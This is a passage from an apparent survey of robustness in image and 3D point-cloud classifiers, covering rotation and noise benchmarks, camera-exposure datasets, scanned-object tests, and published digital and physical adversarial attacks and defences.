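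Those chatbots are now several generations old, and the newer results concern different tasks or smaller models. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), nine CLIP-type networks scored 28% to 34% on pictures with varied viewpoints and 56% to 63% on pictures with varied backgrounds. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether networks could match parts of an object between views, and even DINOv3, one of the best, generally did worse as the views moved apart. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) asked nine open-source vision-language models about pairs of pictures. They were right 84.2% of the time about whether an object had turned, but 39.2% of the time when choosing among three ranges for the angle. Guessing would score 33.3% on that second task, and people scored 88.9%. A model can name a chair correctly without being able to estimate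 how far it has turned, so this result does not show that models fail to name rotated objects.

In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated misleading 3D changes from a single photograph, whereas ViewFool needs 100, and reproduced some of them with real objects. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged. It generates several transformed versions of a picture, including views from other angles, and gives the classifier the one that looks most typical. This made CLIP more robust to rotation in two and three dimensions.

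### Turning a point cloud

Rotating a point cloud is simpler than rotating an object in a photograph, because no surface appears or disappears. Every point moves, but all distances between points stay the same. A point at distance r from the axis moves by

2r · sin(angle / 2)

In a point cloud that fills a ball of radius 1, a 3-degree rotation moves the outermost points by about 0.05, which is the limit per coordinate that Sun and colleagues set for their attacks. A 15-degree rotation, the largest in ModelNet40-C, moves them by 0.26. Rotations of up to 15 degrees roughly quadrupled PointNet's error.

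PointNet is sensitive to pose because it works directly on coordinates and the usual version of ModelNet40 aligns the objects in each class. A network trained on it can learn that chairs have a seat at a certain height and a back on a certain side. These patterns hold in the test set but fail when a chair lies on its side.

Papers usually test random rotations and describe the setting with a pair of symbols, the first for training and the second for testing. "z" means that shapes rotate only about the vertical axis, and "SO(3)" means that they rotate in any direction. The three settings are "z/z", "z/SO(3)" and "SO(3)/SO(3)". In "z/SO(3)", tilted shapes appear only in testing.

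An attacker would choose the worst rotation for each shape. As with random noise, a classifier can do well on average and still fail on every shape in the worst case. *ART-Point* (2022) describes such an attack and uses it for adversarial training, which had previously covered only shifted or missing points:

min over θ of the average of ( max over rotations R of L(θ, R·X, y) )

X is the point cloud, and R rotates it without changing its shape, so the true label stays valid. This training still gives no guarantee for rotations that the search did not find.

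Other researchers build networks whose output cannot depend on the object's orientation. RIConv and its successors, RIConv++ and RISurConv, replace coordinates with distances and angles measured against axes computed from each point's neighbours. These axes turn with the object, so the measurements stay the same. Vector Neurons instead use 3D vectors as internal features, which rotate with the input.

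Noise that barely changes the coordinates can tilt the local axes a lot. If two neighbouring points are 0.05 apart and noise moves each one sideways by 0.01, in opposite directions, an axis drawn through them tilts by about 22 degrees.

### Ten networks under rotation, noise and occlusion

Chowdhury and colleagues measured this trade-off in the broadest comparison so far. They trained five ordinary networks, three rotation-invariant ones of the RIConv family and two built with Vector Neurons, each separately on five datasets. The datasets were ModelNet40, ShapeNet and three made from real things: ABO (products), ScanObjectNN (objects in rooms) and S3DIS (parts of buildings).

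They turned the shapes by 20 to 120 degrees about each of three axes, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.05, or removed the points that a camera in a random position could not see. Their main measure is embedding drift. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes for a shape just before it chooses a class. The cosine similarity s of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Drift is the loss of similarity between a reference change and the harshest one:

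D = s(original, reference change) − s(original, harshest change)

For noise, the reference level is 0.005 and the harshest is 0.05. If similarity is 0.98 at the reference level and 0.87 at the harshest, D is the difference, 0.11. For rotation, the two angles are 80 and 120 degrees, which makes D harder to interpret. A network that already fails to recognize the shape at 80 degrees cannot do much worse at 120, so its D will be low. D can even be negative, as it was for PointNet (−0.210) when shapes rolled sideways. For the rotation-invariant networks, a low D is convincing evidence of robustness because their accuracy also stayed nearly constant at all angles.

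The table gives the average drift, where lower is better.

| Network | Rotation about the vertical axis, ModelNet40 | Noise, ModelNet40 | Noise, ShapeNet | Noise, ABO | Noise, ScanObjectNN | Noise, S3DIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.259 | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.268 | 0.485 | 0.763 |
| PointNet++ | 0.066 | 0.454 | 0.333 | 0.712 | 0.844 | 0.880 |
| DGCNN | 0.169 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.583 |
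| PointMLP | 0.024 | 0.264 | 0.084 | 0.331 | 0.388 | 0.359 |
| Point Transformer | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.224 | 0.428 | 0.659 |
| RIConv | −0.0003 | 0.447 | 0.582 | 0.647 | 0.712 | 0.655 |
| RIConv++ | −0.0005 | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.673 | 0.774 | 0.752 |
| RISurConv | 0.002 | 0.529 | 0.671 | 0.764 | 0.744 | 0.836 |
| VN-PointNet | below 0.0001 | 0.332 | 0.362 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 0.619 |
| VN-DGCNN | below 0.0001 | 0.154 | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.536 | 0.626 |

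The RIConv family hardly drifts under rotation but is among the weakest under noise on every dataset except S3DIS, where the differences between families are smaller. The clearest comparison is between PointNet and VN-PointNet, which share a basic design. On ModelNet40, the rotation-proof VN-PointNet drifts more than twice as much under noise as PointNet. PointNet++ is an exception to this trade-off between rotation and noise robustness, since it is not built to ignore rotation but is about as sensitive to noise as the RIConv family. No family was consistently better under occlusion.

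All ten networks drifted more under noise on ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40 (0.367 against 0.105 for DGCNN). Noise tests on CAD shapes may therefore underestimate drift on scanned objects. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the ScanObjectNN networks were also trained on fewer shapes (200 against 450) and on different classes.

Drift measures how far an embedding moves, but a large movement matters only if it changes the network's prediction. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore also ranked the networks by accuracy, and the order was nearly the same as the ranking by drift.

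### Training a network to ignore rotation

Chowdhury and colleagues then asked whether ordinary networks could learn what the others have built in. To test this, they used the retraining that improved accuracy on the occluded shapes of ModelNet40-C. It adds one term to the loss:

loss = usual loss + 0.5 · Σ (1 − s(original, changed shape))

PointMLP and RIConv++ tied at 82.3% accuracy over all the corruptions of ModelNet40-C, which include rotated, noisy and partly hidden versions of each shape. Over three training runs, PointNet++ averaged 82.3% and RIConv++ 82.1%, and which of the two scored higher varied from run to run.

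This tie is limited evidence for the training method, because DGCNN had scored 80.6% without it and the rotations in ModelNet40-C are too small for a network to benefit from ignoring large ones. A control experiment also showed that most of the benefit came from the altered shapes themselves. Training on them without the extra term raised accuracy by 12.3 points under occlusion and 17.0 under the LiDAR pattern, slightly more than training with it. The term limited the loss of accuracy on rotated and bent shapes to about 1 point, compared with 5 to 6 points without it.

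To test large rotations, Chowdhury and colleagues retrained the five ordinary networks with rotations of up to 270 degrees in either direction about each axis. They then rotated 300 test shapes in steps of 10 degrees about four axes, giving 144 settings. RIConv++ scored between 90.7% and 94.7% in every setting. PointMLP scored 3.7 percentage points lower on average and never more than 6.7 points lower, while PointNet++ scored 10.4 points lower than RIConv++ on average. The gaps were about as large for upright shapes as for overturned ones.

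The wider training lowered DGCNN's accuracy from 95.0% to 84.7% on unaltered shapes and from 87.3% to 72.0% under the heaviest noise. Ordinary networks that learn to ignore rotation can therefore lose robustness to noise, much like networks specially built to ignore rotation.

These results come from ten classes per dataset (seven for S3DIS), chosen to exclude shapes such as bottles and vases that look the same after a turn about the vertical axis. Training was short, and the networks score below their best published accuracy. The accuracy at each angle is an average over 300 shapes, so it can stay level while different shapes fail at different angles. Nobody tested an attacker who picks the worst of the 144 settings for each shape. Such an attacker could push PointMLP well below its average accuracy, but should gain almost nothing against VN-PointNet, whose accuracy was 87.3% in every setting.

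## Data recorded by real cameras and 3D scanners

Most of the tests so far start from a finished file and change its pixels or coordinates. In real use, a sensor produces that file, and every stage between the object and the classifier can alter the data.

### From light to pixels

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides taking a digital photograph into four stages: light reaches the camera, the sensor converts it into an electrical signal, the camera processes the signal, and it saves the result as an image. Later stages cannot restore information lost in earlier ones.

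Aperture, shutter speed and ISO control a photograph's exposure. Aperture is the width of the lens opening, and a wide one leaves less of the scene in focus. Shutter speed is how long the sensor collects light, and a slow one blurs movement. ISO is the sensitivity setting, which brightens the picture without collecting more light, and a high one brings out noise. ImageNet-C imitates these effects with its blur, noise and brightness corruptions, but it applies them to pictures that were already well exposed. Darkening such a picture doesn't reproduce an overexposed one, in which the sky and a white dog are the same flat white.

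Sensor noise comes partly from the light itself. A pixel that collects N photons has a random error of about √N photons, which is 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100, so dark areas are relatively noisier. ImageNet-C simulates this shot noise, but adds it independently to each pixel of the finished image. In a camera, the noise enters before image processing, which smooths it and spreads it over neighbouring pixels.

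The processing also corrects for the colour of the light and adjusts contrast. None of the image benchmarks described so far isolates this stage, so they can't measure how well a classifier trained on one camera maker's colours works on another's. Compression comes last. ImageNet-C includes it by applying extra JPEG compression to photographs that were mostly JPEG files already. The usual adversarial attack edits the finished pixel values, so it comes after all of these steps.

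### Photographing ImageNet again

Baek, Park and colleagues built ImageNet-ES to test classifiers under different exposures and lighting with a real camera. They took 2,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, showed them one at a time on a large screen in a dark room, and photographed the screen 202,000 times. Two ceiling lamps were either on or off. For the test set, they photographed half of the pictures, each with 5 automatic and 27 manual exposures under each lighting condition. The manual exposures combine three values each of ISO (250, 2,000 and 16,000), shutter speed (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and aperture (f/5, f/9 and f/16).

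The brightest of these 27 combinations of settings gives about 160,000 times the brightness of the darkest, so some photographs are almost black and others almost white. An average over all 27 poorly represents ordinary photography, since no photographer would choose most of them.

A screen gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the lamps. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them from 28 cm away under six lighting conditions. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs. They also introduce Lens, a method that takes all 27 manual exposures and uses the one on which the classifier is most confident. The table gives accuracy for some of the 12 networks they tested.

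| Network | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, average of 27 | Screen, Lens | Prints, automatic | Prints, average of 27 | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 12.0% | 43.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 85.3% | 30.8% | 18.5% | 55.3% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 29.3% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 35.3% | 82.9% |
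| Average of all 12 | 90.7% | 59.8% | 65.6% | 85.6% | 34.2% | 21.4% | 59.8% |

Photographing a screen lowers accuracy only slightly if the exposure is right. With the best manual setting, chosen in hindsight, ResNet-50 scored 80.1%, about 6 points below its score on the originals, and OpenCLIP-h lost no accuracy. The large networks trained on web-scale collections also lost much less under automatic exposure, but even the best of them lost about 32 points on the prints.

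The automatic-exposure results are harder to interpret. On the screen, nine of the 12 networks did worse with automatic exposure than with the average of 27 settings, some of which produced nearly black or nearly white pictures. Baek, Park and colleagues conclude that automatic exposure suits human taste rather than classifiers. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) suggests that the camera may have measured the light over a different area from the one the classifier later received, which could also explain the large gap between Lens and automatic exposure on the prints. The paper adds that checking this would require the uncropped photographs, and that differences in cameras and lenses may also matter. It found no clear evidence that harder lighting alone explains the gap. Measuring light over a different area could also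 explain the screen results, because a camera that sets its exposure partly from a dark room will overexpose a bright screen. Until the cause is established, the automatic-exposure figures are a poor estimate of how classifiers do on ordinary snapshots.

Baek, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and tested it on ImageNet-C and on the manual exposures of ImageNet-ES.

| Fine-tuning | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
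|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With basic and advanced digital distortions | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| With ImageNet-ES photographs instead | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| With both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on digitally distorted images raised the score on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not help with real changes of exposure. Training on real photographs helped with the exposure changes but not with ImageNet-C. As with simulated corruptions, each kind of training helped mainly with the test it resembled, and the real training photographs were taken with the same camera and in the same room as the test photographs.

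In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same with CLIP. It scored 87.6% on the original images, 49.0% on photos of the screen taken with automatic exposure, and 37.7% on photos of the prints taken the same way. TPT, a method that adjusts CLIP to each test image, raised the screen score to 55.7%, but only to 49.7% when it also used digital variations in hue, saturation and brightness. Their own method takes several exposures, keeps those whose internal features are closest to those of typical ImageNet images, and combines CLIP's predictions for them by voting. It scored 87.9% on the screen and 67.3% on the prints.

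Lens needs 2.4 seconds to take all 27 photographs, so the full version suits scenes that stay still. It can also use only the 18 fastest exposures, which take 0.16 seconds. With this change, the accuracy of a small ResNet-18 fell from 73.8% to 73.7% on the screen and from 34.6% to 25.1% on the prints, probably because prints need longer exposures. TENT, which had helped with simulated occlusion of 3D shapes, lowered the same network's accuracy on photographs of the screen taken with automatic exposure from 39.2% to 32.0%.

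Both datasets still consist of photographs of flat pictures, so a lamp can't cast a shadow behind a dog in the picture, and the original photograph fixes the view. ObjectNet contains photographs of real objects in assigned poses, but it doesn't control exposure as the other two datasets do.

### From a surface to a point cloud

A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel, for example by projecting an infrared pattern and working out how far it has shifted. A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and times their return:

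distance = speed of light × time / 2

When a 3D scanner measures distance by timing a light pulse's round trip, a timing error of 0.2 billionths of a second shifts the measured distance by 3 cm. Neither a camera nor a 3D scanner records the far side of an object in a single image or scan.

A LiDAR scanner's beams spread apart with distance. If its scan lines are 2 degrees apart, they are 35 cm apart at 10 m, and about three of them hit a chair one metre high. With points every 0.2 degrees along each line, a chair half a metre wide returns roughly 40 points, compared with the 1,024 that ModelNet40 supplies. Some of these points may be missing because black surfaces return little light, mirrors reflect it away from the scanner, and glass lets it through. A program must then separate the chair's points from the floor's.

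| Step | Benchmarks that represent it | Benchmarks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| One visible side | ModelNet40-C (simulated); ScanObjectNN, in part | ModelNet40, ShapeNet, ModelNet40-E |
| Range error | ModelNet40-E (simulated); ScanObjectNN, smoothed | ModelNet40, ShapeNet, the one-sided shapes of ModelNet40-C |
| Beam pattern | ModelNet40-C (simulated) | ModelNet40, ShapeNet, ScanObjectNN |
| Gaps caused by the material | ScanObjectNN, as holes | all sets made from CAD models, whose gaps ignore material |
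| Separation from the background | ScanObjectNN | all sets made from CAD models, apart from added stray points |

The objects in ScanObjectNN come from rooms scanned with a moving depth camera. Software merged the many views of each room into one surface, which filled in some of the objects' hidden sides and averaged out some of the range error, so the dataset only partly reproduces these two effects of real sensing. Sampling 1,024 points from each object then removes the sensor's own pattern of points. A robot that has to classify an object from a single scan therefore faces a harder problem than this dataset poses.

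### ScanObjectNN

Uy and colleagues took the objects from two collections of scanned interiors, SceneNN and ScanNet. They chose 700 of more than 1,600 scenes, examined every object by hand, corrected labels, and discarded objects that were ambiguous, too sparse or badly reconstructed. That left 2,902 objects in 15 classes: bag, bed, bin, box, cabinet, chair, desk, display, door, pillow, shelf, sink, sofa, table and toilet. The smallest class, bag, has 78 objects, and the largest, chair, has 395.

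The dataset has six variants:

- OBJ_ONLY contains the object alone, cut out along hand-checked boundaries.
- OBJ_BG adds everything else inside the object's bounding box, such as floor, wall or a neighbouring object.
- PB_T25 shifts the box at random by up to 25% of its size, which cuts off part of the object and brings in more background.
- PB_T25_R also rotates the box about the vertical axis.
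- PB_T50_R raises the shift to 50%.
- PB_T50_RS, the hardest, also changes the size of the box.

The four shifted variants imitate the output of a detector that has found an object but not its exact outline. Each variant has up to five random versions of every object, for a maximum of 14,510, because Uy and colleagues dropped any version that kept less than half of the object's points.

They trained six networks on ModelNet40 and tested them on the scans, then trained and tested the same networks on scans from different scenes.

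| Network | CAD to CAD | CAD to OBJ_ONLY | CAD to hardest | Scans to scans, OBJ_ONLY | Scans to scans, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DmFV | 91.4% | 30.9% | 24.9% | 73.8% | 63.0% |
| PointNet | 89.2% | 42.3% | 31.1% | 79.2% | 68.2% |
| SpiderCNN | 90.0% | 44.2% | 30.9% | 79.5% | 73.7% |
| PointNet++ | 90.7% | 43.6% | 32.0% | 84.3% | 77.9% |
| DGCNN | 92.2% | 49.3% | 36.8% | 86.2% | 78.1% |
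| PointCNN | 92.5% | 32.2% | 24.6% | 85.5% | 78.5% |

PointCNN was the most accurate network on ModelNet40 but one of the two least accurate when trained on ModelNet40 and tested on scans. A lead of a few tenths of a percentage point on CAD models evidently does not predict which network will work well on scans.

The columns are not strictly comparable. ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN share only 11 classes, so the transfer tests cover those 11, while the other tests cover all 40 ModelNet40 classes or all 15 ScanObjectNN classes. Uy and colleagues also removed the background for the transfer tests, because CAD models have none. A closer comparison is between DGCNN's scores on the hardest variant with the background removed, which were 81.5% after training on scans without background and 36.8% after training on CAD models.

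Most of the loss therefore comes from training a classifier on one kind of data and using it on another. DGCNN's accuracy was only 6 points lower when it was trained and tested on clean scans (86.2%) than when it was trained and tested on CAD models (92.2%), even though the scans supplied about a quarter as many training objects.

Transfer from scans to CAD models works somewhat better than the reverse. DGCNN scored 58.7% on the shared classes of ModelNet40 after training on the hardest scans without background. Uy and colleagues recommend training on real data for this reason, though part of the advantage must come from the test, since complete, clean shapes are easier to recognise. After training with background included, DGCNN recognised every CAD table but only 9% of the beds and 12% of the desks. Beds and desks usually stand against a wall, where a scanner cannot record every side, so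 complete ones differ from the training scans.

Background mostly hurt classification here, although it can help because certain objects tend to occur together. Uy and colleagues added a second output to PointNet++ that marks which points belong to the object, and trained both outputs together. This raised accuracy on the hardest variant from 77.9% to 80.2%.

### The same attacks on scanned objects

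An attack might be expected to work better on scans, because the classifier is less sure of them, or worse, because a network trained on messy objects has learned to ignore small irregularities. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, tried one attack on both kinds of data. Their attack moves as few points as possible, by minimising

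λ₁ · (number of points moved) + λ₂ · D(P, P′) + h(P′)

D is the distance between the original cloud P and the altered cloud P′, and h is how far the true class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class, or zero if it doesn't. A count of points has no useful gradient, so the search gives each point a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights using gradients, and finally moves every point with a nonzero weight.

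| Network | Success, ModelNet40 | Success, scans | Points moved, ModelNet40 | Points moved, scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.4% | 91.7% | 36 | 34 |
| PointNet++ | 88.8% | 94.1% | 59 | 50 |
| DGCNN | 62.2% | 66.5% | 107 | 103 |
| SpiderCNN | 89.9% | 86.3% | 57 | 57 |
| PointASNL | 72.2% | 55.9% | 45 | 47 |

On both datasets, moving under 4% of a shape's 1,024 points was enough to make PointNet misclassify it. About half of the moved points were critical points, and 80% were at or near a critical point. Xiang and colleagues' attack, which Kim and colleagues modified to count any wrong answer as a success, moved more than 950 points and succeeded slightly less often.

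PointNet misclassifies about 27% of these scanned objects before any attack, which may inflate the reported success rate. If Kim and colleagues counted all of those errors as successes, the attack succeeded on about 89% of the scans that PointNet had classified correctly. The same calculation gives 88% for ModelNet40, so the two rates are close with or without this correction. The scans came from OBJ_BG, which Kim and colleagues call the most challenging variant, though the four shifted variants are meant to be harder. Nampoothiry and colleagues used the hardest variant and reported 100% success against both PointNet and DGCNN, but with their very loose budget.

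Attacks carry over well to scans. Kim and colleagues also found the altered scans hard to tell from scans with ordinary noise, which helps the attacker. Scans already have many points slightly out of place, so a displaced point is less noticeable than it would be on a smooth CAD surface.

### A defence that lost half its gain

Defences have a harder time. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, proposed Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition (MAPR), which rests on the idea that a classifier's answer should change only when the surface does. For every point, MAPR adds 17 numbers to the three coordinates, describing the curvature around the point and the arrangement of its neighbours. During training, it also makes a slightly rotated and jittered copy of each cloud and adds a penalty to the loss:

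penalty = λ · (difference between the two answers) / (difference between the two sets of surface numbers)

The penalty is large when the network's answer changes but the numbers describing the surface hardly change. Alonso and colleagues tested five networks against eight attacks, using ordinary training, adversarial training and MAPR. The table averages their results over the five networks. "Filtered" means that a program first deleted points far from their neighbours, as in the first step of DUP-Net. PGD is the L∞ version with 20 steps.

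| Training | ModelNet40, eight attacks | ModelNet40, filtered | ModelNet40, PGD only | Scans, eight attacks | Scans, filtered | Scans, PGD only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.0% | 67.6% | 21.0% | 25.9% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial | 57.5% | 73.6% | 38.4% | 31.6% | 42.7% | 8.4% |
| MAPR | 67.1% | 76.8% | 54.0% | 34.8% | 41.9% | 12.4% |

MAPR raised accuracy under attack by 20.0 points over ordinary training on ModelNet40 and by 8.8 on the hardest variant of ScanObjectNN. The smaller gain on the scans isn't explained by the ordinary networks' lower accuracy on unaltered data (76%, against 91% on ModelNet40). The attacks lowered these networks' accuracy by 43 points on ModelNet40 and 50 on the scans, and MAPR recovered 46% of the loss on ModelNet40 but only 18% on the scans.

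Alonso and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the variability of real scans. A more specific reason may be that curvature is easy to estimate on a clean CAD surface but hard to estimate reliably on a bumpy scan with pieces of floor attached. The surface numbers matter to the method. On ModelNet40, PointNet++ gained 0.8 points from them alone, 8.2 from the penalty alone, and 27.3 from the two together.

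An ordinarily trained network with stray points filtered from its input matched unfiltered MAPR on ModelNet40's CAD models and beat it on the scans. When every method used this filter, MAPR's lead over ordinary training shrank to 9.2 points on ModelNet40 and 2.9 on the scans. Adversarial training then did slightly better than MAPR on the scans, although it trailed MAPR on ModelNet40.

All of these figures probably overstate the networks' robustness. One of the eight attacks is mild: it removes 100 of 2,048 points, and it lowered ordinary networks' accuracy on scans by less than 2 percentage points. The paper gives no perturbation budget for its tests. It also reports that an attack built on several substitute networks reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 2.4%, while PGD, with full access to the network, reduced it only to 11.4%. Better results from an attack with less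 access are one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, so either the budgets differed or PGD was too weak. Under PGD alone, the best average accuracy on scans was already only 12.4%.

### Five millimetres on a chair

Attack papers measure changes in units of the object's radius, which makes them hard to compare with a scanner's errors. Xiang and colleagues report an average L2 change of 0.3032. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, that is 0.0095 of the radius per point, or about 5 mm on a chair that fits in a ball of radius 0.5 m. Later papers allow much larger changes on the same chair.

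| Attack | Shift, in radii | Shift on the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, average | 0.0095 | 5 mm |
| Sun and colleagues, limit per coordinate | 0.05 | 25 mm |
| Ji and colleagues, limit per coordinate | 0.16 | 80 mm |
| Tang and colleagues, larger limit per coordinate | 0.45 | 225 mm |
| Nampoothiry and colleagues, limit per point | 0.55 | 275 mm |

Khoshelham and Oude Elberink (2012), in *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications*, found that the random error of Microsoft's first Kinect depth camera grew from a few millimetres at close range to about 4 cm at 5 metres. Velodyne lists a typical range accuracy of ±3 cm for its VLP-16, a LiDAR scanner common in research. On the chair, 3 cm is 0.06 of the radius. This is six times the average shift in Xiang and colleagues' attack and slightly more than the limit Sun and colleagues set per coordinate.

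Range error of this size doesn't have the same effect as an attack, because it doesn't push all the points towards one wrong answer. But it does hide an attack made by editing the scan after the sensor has recorded it. Nobody could distinguish 5 mm edits from measurement error, even by scanning the chair again. The same error hinders an attacker who reshapes the chair itself, because it is several times as large as a 5 mm change and obscures that change in the scan.

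If the errors are independent, averaging 36 readings of the same spot reduces an error of 3 cm to 5 mm, which is one reason reconstructed rooms look smoother than single scans. Averaging does not remove errors that are the same in every reading, such as those from poor calibration.

The comparison also depends on the object's size. On a cup, the same 0.0095 is far below what either sensor can measure, but on a car with a radius of 2.3 m it is about 2 cm, close to the LiDAR scanner's stated accuracy.

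## Attacks that must pass through a physical sensor

In a physical attack, the attacker can modify only the object, not the file the sensor produces. The printer, light, distance, angle, sensor and cropping software all alter the modification before it reaches the classifier.

Suppose an attack brightens and darkens alternate pixels in a checkerboard. If a camera photographs a print of the picture from far enough away that each new pixel covers a two-by-two block of old ones, the two brighter and two darker pixels in each block cancel out. A checkerboard with squares eight pixels wide would still appear in the photograph, with squares four pixels wide. Fine patterns are therefore easily lost, but ordinary attacks on stored files do nothing to avoid them.

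An attacker has even less control with 3D shapes. A 3D printer can't leave a point floating in the air, and a scanner samples new points from the finished surface, so the points the attacker placed are lost.

### Photographs of printed pictures

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether altered pictures still fool a classifier after printing. They attacked ImageNet pictures using full knowledge of Inception-v3. Their three attacks were FGSM, an attack that took many small steps (much like PGD), and one that took small steps towards the class that the network considered least likely. They printed the pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a hand-held phone in normal indoor light, from roughly straight ahead. Codes in the corners of each page let a program straighten the pictures and crop them to their original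 size.

Their measure is the destruction rate, computed over pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack:

destruction rate = (pictures wrong as attacked files but right as photographs) / (pictures wrong as attacked files)

The table gives results for a budget of 16/255, with about 100 pictures per attack.

| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
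|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the attacks' order of strength. The attack that was strongest on the digital files, leaving only 1% correctly classified, became the weakest. Accuracy on photographs of unaltered pictures was 71% to 80%. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, printing and photographing stopped 61% to 82% of the adversarial examples from fooling the classifier.

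Because an attacker can choose which pictures to print, Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test with pictures that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence. At 16/255, this lowered FGSM's destruction rate to 5.1% but raised the rates for the other two attacks to 60.0% and 87.5%. They suggest that the small-step attacks reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel changes that are lost when the picture is photographed. In simulation, brightness and contrast changes had little effect on the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the small-step ones.

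### A stop sign from a moving car

Kurakin and colleagues had kept the camera in front of the page. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a car's camera views a sign from many distances and angles. They tested YOLO, an object detector, which is a program that finds objects in a picture and draws a labelled box around each. They altered pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and counted how often YOLO still found a stop sign. They computed some of the attacks on YOLO and others on a separate sign classifier.

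| Printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (100 signs) | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM on the detector | 57% | 29% |
| Many small steps on the detector | 29% | 27% |
| Smallest-change search on the detector | 34% | 33% |
| Unaltered (30 signs) | 67% | 30% |
| FGSM on the classifier | 47% | 7% |
| Many small steps on the classifier | 40% | 20% |
| Smallest-change search on the classifier | 67% | 34% |

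The detector attacks that had worked at 0.5 metres made no difference at 1.5 metres. But YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the test is weak evidence about a detector that detects distant signs well. The FGSM attack on the classifier became stronger with distance, although its 7% and the 30% for unaltered signs amount to only about two and nine signs. FGSM's pattern was coarser, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern works best at a particular distance, which need not be the shortest.

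They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They argued that a car could therefore take a majority vote over many frames. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that such patterns exist, at least for a classifier. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for one change that works on average over many ways of seeing the object. It chooses x′ to maximise

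average over t of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in brightness. P is the probability the classifier assigns to a wrong class chosen in advance, d measures the visible difference in colour, and λ is the weight given to that difference. For a 3D object, x is the colouring of its surface, and t renders the object from a random viewpoint under random lighting.

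Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, then printed two coloured objects and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. The classifier was again Inception-v3, and they had full access to it.

| Test | Chosen wrong class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pictures, simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 coloured 3D models, simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
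| Printed turtle, to be read as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, to be read as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the printing did not cause the errors. Many of the other wrong answers were similar to the target class, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

This addresses Lu and colleagues' objection about viewing angle better than their objection about distance. The search covered every rotation, but the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance in their tests. An EOT attack isn't guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and widening the range generally requires a larger change to the object. Some of the altered objects were already visibly different from the originals, though still recognisable.

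### Paper again, with more pages

Later print tests show that an attack can work better on paper than as a digital file. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with a newer phone and perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks stopped working once printed. Versions that used the classifier's outputs on printed and photographed copies reduced accuracy to zero in many cases but did poorly as files, so anyone testing only the files would have dismissed them.

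The largest measurement is in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), which covers 144,000 printed and scanned adversarial examples for classifiers that read ballots. The attacks that were most effective on the digital images were not the most effective after printing and scanning. The attacks whose noise was best preserved by printing were not the most successful either, so a printer that reproduces the noise accurately does not necessarily help the attacker.

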